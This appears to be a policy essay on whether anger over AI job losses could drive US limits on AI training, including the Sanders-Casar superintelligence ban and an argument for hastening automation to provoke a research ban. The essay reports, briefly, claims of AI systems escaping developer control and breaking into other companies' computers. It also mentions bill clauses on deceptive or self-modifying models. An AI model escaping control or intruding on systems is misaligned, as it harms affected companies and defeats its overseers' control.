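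Some of those data centers would have been late anyway. In February, Axios reported that as many as half of the world's projects due in 2026 could face delays, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. A moratorium doesn't reduce compute if the site can't get electricity. Moratoria also take time to cause a shortage, and companies can use that time to get them repealed or wait for them to expire. Memphis's 135-day pause will probably end before a data center started on the day it passed could have opened.

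## Licensing and bans backed by anger at AI companies

A data center moratorium affects training only through the supply of compute. Congress could also forbid large training runs or require a license for them, and a bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would do both. If anger over lost jobs helped pass such a law, premise 5 would fail, even if the sponsors were mainly concerned about other dangers. Two researchers have argued that people who fear advanced AI should try to make this happen.

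### Mass displacement as a route to a ban

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) assume that humanity may not survive without a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, and look for a movement strong enough to get one. Other philosophers had proposed using AI accidents as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, that a huge one might come too late, and that the most dangerous models might cause no accidents until they were too powerful to stop. They argue that mass job losses would be harder to explain away.

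In one scenario, AI replaces workers faster than they can find new jobs or learn new trades. Some don't retrain because they expect AI to take over the new trade before they qualify. The displaced workers get angry, as the Luddites did, and unions organize them in many countries at once. Employers' associations and small business owners may join in if AI threatens them with heavy losses. This coalition makes governments sign and enforce an international ban on frontier research. Its members want to freeze AI before it can take more jobs, and protection from extremely powerful AI is a side effect.

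The scenario depends on AI displacing people quickly. If it displaced them gradually, new kinds of work would absorb some of them, governments would placate others with small concessions, and many would blame themselves for not learning the right skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that opponents of advanced AI might, for a while, support faster automation and oppose anything that softens it, including labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income.

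Sterri and Skjelbred also consider banning only the deployment of AI, and expect that to fail. Few people would support the ban before AI clearly threatened their jobs, so it would be a temporary victory at best. Investors could keep funding research while they looked for loopholes or tried to change public opinion. The better the unused models became, the harder it would be to keep them off the market. When the ban collapsed, employers would adopt years of improvements at once, so unemployment would rise more suddenly than if there had been no ban. Nobody would have tested the models gradually in ordinary use, either. Sterri and Skjelbred thus accept premise 3, that remedies aimed at the use of AI leave training lawful, but they take it as a reason to demand more than a ban on deployment.

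Sterri and Skjelbred concede that their plan is "ethically dubious". It may be wrong to cause serious harm, or even to allow it, to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. Mass unemployment could also make catastrophes more likely, since skilled people with no work might misuse AI, and angry voters might elect authoritarian governments that wouldn't cooperate on a ban. They reply that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, if the firms give proper notice, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. Allowing layoffs is therefore more acceptable than allowing accidents. But an activist who speeds up layoffs to provoke a ban can't rely fully on this excuse, because a successful ban would cut off some of the long-run benefits.

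Activists who had sped up layoffs would also have trouble leading a workers' movement against them. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine one group speeding up automation while another organizes the people it harms, and they wonder whether such a plan could stay secret. They published the idea in an academic journal, and no AI safety group is known to be following it.

They expect the backlash to come early enough because AI companies must sell products widely before investors will fund more dangerous models. Events so far count against this. By late 2026, investors had already funded models that some of the developers considered dangerous, while AI had no visible effect on total employment.

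### Why a worker would want research stopped

According to the mismatch argument, anger over lost jobs need not lead to a demand for a research ban. Sterri and Skjelbred argue against banning only deployment, and their reasoning should persuade people who fear human extinction, but a rule on AI use in claims handling would protect a claims handler more immediately.

But part of their case does apply to workers. A use restriction lasts only as long as its supporters can defend it, and each better model gives employers more reason to fight it. The East Coast port contract, which bans fully automated equipment, expires on September 30, 2030. If machines could run a port at a fraction of today's cost by then, employers would accept a much longer strike to end the ban. Dockworkers would have more bargaining power in 2030 if nobody had developed those machines, so they have some reason to want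 the research stopped, though they haven't asked for that.

A ban on research is also easier to explain than separate rules for insurers, law firms and ports. People who trust neither AI companies nor regulators may prefer an outright ban to a permit system that only experts understand.

Workers' interests explain international cooperation less well. When researchers asked Americans and Spaniards about factories that were closing, people opposed replacement by foreign workers more than replacement by machines. American workers who feel that way may not want a ban that gives up their country's lead in AI, and they would need to trust the Chinese government to enforce its half of the agreement. Unions in a country without a frontier laboratory might even welcome a laboratory that had to leave the United States.

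Workers therefore seem unlikely to come up with the demand on their own. Sterri and Skjelbred assume that someone else will "channel public anger" into it, so premise 5 depends heavily on the politicians and campaigners who might do so.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Before Sanders, no prominent US politician had proposed banning superintelligence outright, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23.

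The bill would permanently ban both the development and deployment of superintelligence. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The definition based on human performance is broader than the usual meaning of the word, since a system would only have to equal people to meet it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. If he was right, the ban might cover a product already on sale. A system that equals people at a broad range of mental tasks is roughly what an employer would need to replace most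 office workers. The ban would therefore give people who fear for their jobs much of what they want, although the summary doesn't mention jobs.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The European Union uses the same threshold, and California's and New York's are ten times higher. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed would reach it in about three days, so the pause would stop every serious attempt at a new frontier model. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the department would be a cabinet agency, a Senate that supported the pause could probably prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary.

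After the pause, the bill would license both the training and the release of advanced AI. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell it. The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

It is less clear what would happen to a model with what the bill calls "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Roll Call says the bill would ban such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. If the bill does ban them, the department could prohibit many models well short of superintelligence.

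People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence abroad.

The bill's best-known supporters work in the industry it would restrict. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the current path is an "existential catastrophe". Cappelletti names no union among the supporters. Even Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive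 of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary, though he said Sanders and Casar deserved credit.

The bill had not yet been assigned a number when its sponsors unveiled it. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like every other pending bill, it will lapse in January.

### What the sponsors are angry about

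In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Sanders and Casar justify the ban mainly by the danger of losing control of AI and don't mention jobs. They cite recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and broke into other companies' computers. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accuse them of racing ahead instead. Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and Casar says the most advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

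Sanders had used nearly the same phrase about oligarchs in June, when he introduced the bill for a public stake in large AI companies. But *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists jobs first among the things he says AI threatens, ahead of privacy and mental health. Three days after announcing the ban, Casar urged Americans to resist both AI job losses and the "AI oligarchs", according to Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026).

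The five measures below, all from Sanders, Casar or both, show how the stated danger and the effect on training vary:

| Measure, 2026 | Lead sponsors | Danger they stress | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium, March | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Job loss, along with loss of control | Limits compute |
| AI sovereign wealth fund, June | Sanders | Corporate power; jobs, privacy, mental health | Depends on how the public uses its votes |
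| Token and revenue tax, August | Casar | Mass unemployment | Little or none |
| Superintelligence ban, September | Sanders, Casar | Loss of control; corporate power | Bans, pauses and licenses it |
| Resolution against an AI bailout, October | Casar, Waters | A financial crash; corporate power | None, unless AI companies need rescuing |

Casar's tax and ban are compatible. The government could stop companies from training new models while taxing what they earn from existing ones, and spend the money on people those models displace. But Casar put the two policies in separate bills and gives separate reasons for them, so a colleague can vote for the tax and ignore the ban. The data center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would link the two causes more tightly, because builders couldn't resume work until Congress had acted on job displacement.

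Sterri and Skjelbred's reasoning implies that the tax would even hurt the ban's chances. They list taxes on AI deployment among the measures that might keep workers from mobilizing, and Casar would spend the revenue on creating jobs. Some evidence supports this concern, since Kim and Pelc found fewer calls for protection in counties where trade assistance had reached more workers. Casar evidently isn't trying to make workers angrier, and a politician who tried to would probably lose their votes.

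The two bills are politically linked because the same people blame the same companies. They are less closely linked as policy, because the unemployment bill wouldn't limit training and the sponsors of the bill that would were responding mainly to runaway AI. This would be stronger evidence against premise 5 if unions had asked Casar for the ban, but it still shows that a leading advocate for displaced workers can come to support a training limit within a month of proposing a tax.

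The October resolution could reduce AI training, though its sponsors may not have intended that. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), it opposes rescuing companies or executives if an AI investment bubble bursts and supports aggressive federal help for workers, retirees and low-income communities. Rep. Valerie Foushee, who co-sponsored Casar's tax, also signed it. Such resolutions usually have no legal force. But OpenAI needs outside money every year until the end of the decade. If investors stopped providing it and Congress was too angry to lend the company money, that refusal could end more training than most of the bills in the table.

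### Joining safety rules to workers' demands

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024. Leicht recalls that safety advocates sought allies among people whose work AI threatened. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and adopt a written safety plan. The developer would not have needed a license or other state approval to train the model.

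The bill was meant to prevent mass casualties and major cyberattacks. It wouldn't have stopped a studio from replacing an actor, so the union had little to gain directly. Its support shows that a union can back limits on AI developers without getting a job clause in return. But Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them. Twelve days earlier, he had signed two bills that gave performers more control over digital replicas. There is no evidence of a bargain, but the actors got protection from some uses of AI while the conditions on training failed.

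The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combines the causes in one text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Besides rules for frontier developers, it contains several provisions for workers, which Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) describes for employers:

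- Employers who must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff would have to disclose whether AI was a "substantial factor". They would estimate the share of job losses due to AI and explain what they had done to retrain people.
- Employees and contractors at any company could report violations of federal law on AI development or use. Someone whose employer retaliated could get the job back with double the lost pay.
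- The Department of Labor would set up a research hub to study AI's effect on the workforce.

The whistleblower rule could help enforce a federal training limit, if one existed. But the draft's most direct effect on training would be to bar states, for three years, from regulating how companies build and train frontier models. States could still regulate how employers use AI, including to replace workers. The draft would probably override state laws such as California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

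Labor advocates and civil society groups opposed the draft anyway, and a House Democratic commission on AI came out against it within hours. Unions had already insisted that states be free to go beyond any federal AI law.

A Republican proposal similarly combines the two subjects. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, describes a duty for developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users when they design, develop and operate AI. The bill would also require certain companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other job effects every quarter. A court could perhaps apply the duty to careless training, but the duty wouldn't protect a claims handler who has lost a job to AI, because that person isn't a user. An earlier outline from her office included a federal program to evaluate the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

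Both of these federal bills help workers mostly by providing information. A stronger bill might combine unemployment benefits, for members who want them, with a limit on AI training, for members who fear advanced AI. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 30 want both the benefits and the limit, 25 care only about the benefits, and 45 oppose both. A combined bill passes with 55 votes. As long as the 30 refuse to pass the benefits separately, the 25 have to accept the limit to get the benefits.

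AI companies could easily break this majority by telling their allies among the 45 that the companies would accept unemployment benefits but not a training limit. If 26 of those members switched, the benefits would pass without the limit, and the 25 would have no reason to vote for the limit. The 30 would also find it hard to explain to unemployed voters why they had opposed benefits they said they wanted. Some companies are already close to such a deal. Anthropic favors expanding unemployment insurance if unemployment gets bad enough, and OpenAI has promised the construction unions apprenticeships.

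A milder safety law could serve the same purpose as the benefits. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reports. Members who felt they had to act on runaway AI could vote for that bill without restricting any company's training runs.

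### Whether safety advocates should want labor as an ally

In an essay from early 2025, Leicht expected jobs to dominate AI politics and asked how people who worry about catastrophic risk should respond. They could side with the workers and firms that AI threatens, whom Leicht calls incumbents. This might give a slowdown the popular support it lacks, but it would make officials who favor technology harder to persuade. Or they could side with the disruptors, who believe in AI's potential, and present safety as part of making the technology succeed. They would risk losing everything if voters turned against the industry.

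Leicht's other option is to stay out of the fight and offer technical advice to both parties. That avoids making enemies, but politicians would have to take large political risks to support a slowdown or a large international agreement, and they are unlikely to do so for a cause that helps neither side. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because a few organizations that took sides could discredit the rest.

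The superintelligence ban shows both the appeal and the drawback of joining the opponents of AI. Sanders brings a large following, but the press release for the October resolution blames "Trump's deregulation and Republican tax breaks", which few Republicans would endorse however much they feared AI. Some opposition does cross party lines. In September, Sanders attended a conference on AI with the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who also opposes data centers. Leicht expected job losses to split Trump's populist supporters from his allies in the technology industry. In the two groups' December 2024 dispute over visas for skilled foreign workers, many populists were willing to sacrifice some growth to protect American workers, but the technology side mostly won.

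Some potential allies on the left also doubt the danger. Axios mentions critics who see talk of an AI apocalypse as more hype for the industry and want society to focus on AI's effects on people. A union official who agrees with them may see a superintelligence ban as a distraction from layoffs.

The case against allying with opponents of automation predates most of these bills. In December 2022, artists were protesting against AI-generated images, and some people who feared advanced AI hoped to use the protests to slow it down. Matthew Barnett, in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, replied that the artists didn't share this fear and so would support the right rules only by coincidence. AI progress depends on compute, data and better algorithms. If a law blocks one of these, the others keep improving, and progress could jump when the law ends.

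Barnett was most concerned that the wrong rules would make AI harder to control. For example, if copyright law allowed training only on public-domain works, a model might learn the values of people who lived more than 95 years ago. Researchers could also lose access to data they need to make models behave as intended. A bad system might be very difficult to replace once Congress had set it up. Barnett preferred to wait and ask openly for regulation, giving the risk of human extinction from AI as the reason.

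Several readers disagreed. One replied that any rule that makes risky research less profitable slows it, and that the damage to safety research matters only if it exceeds the damage to risky research. Another pointed out that many artists wanted consent and payment, not a ban on training with copyrighted work. But a third reader shared the concern that copyright limits could hold back responsible companies in Western countries and leave the field to less responsible ones elsewhere.

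Barnett's objection is weaker against the superintelligence ban than against a law like the one in the copyright example, because people worried about loss of control helped to justify the ban and it applies directly to the most powerful models. The objection would also be weaker if unions supplied votes for a training limit that safety experts had written. The danger would then be that workers' representatives get what they want and leave, as in the example of the 100 legislators.

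Barnett also made an exception, saying that supporting badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible" if very powerful AI were less than five years away. In 2022, many people thought that was a remote possibility. Anyone who now accepts Clark's estimate that AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 has to consider whether the exception applies.

### The new Congress

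The Democratic victories of November 2026 do more to improve the chances of hearings and a vote on the ban than its chances of becoming law. Sanders's allies will hold the majority in both houses from January. In a Senate speech at the start of December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he looked forward to working with colleagues on a pause and a ban. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he listed job security among the threats, along with privacy, democracy and children's well-being, but that his ultimate concern was humanity's future. Jobs had been missing from the September announcement, so their return suggests Sanders sees some value in combining the causes.

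However, few Democrats have committed to a ban, and President Trump opposes the idea. In September, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead over China. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto of a ban would require many more Republican votes, whatever the size of the new majorities.

Congress sometimes gets around a president by attaching a measure to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill in 2020, and Congress overrode the veto. Democrats could try this with an AI law, but leaders trying to hold two-thirds of both houses would probably drop a training ban before they dropped layoff notices or unemployment benefits.

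Licensing the release of models has a better chance of passing than a ban. The Senate draft for blocking unsafe models takes this approach, and some industry leaders want more oversight. According to Cappelletti, Trump's resistance to regulation put him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. A licensing law would leave training lawful unless Congress covered that stage too. Fisher Phillips plans to watch whether the Great American AI Act gains ground in 2027. If either draft passed and still overrode state laws, training might face fewer limits than before.

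The 2028 presidential election may matter more to the ban than anything the new Congress does. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives consider the ban a top priority for potential Democratic candidates as well as for Congress. Sanders told Wu that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Several likely candidates have published AI plans. A president elected after promising the ban couldn't sign it before January 2029. If layoffs rise sharply before then, candidates will have a strong reason to blame AI companies, and they could promise displaced workers a ban, an income or a new job.
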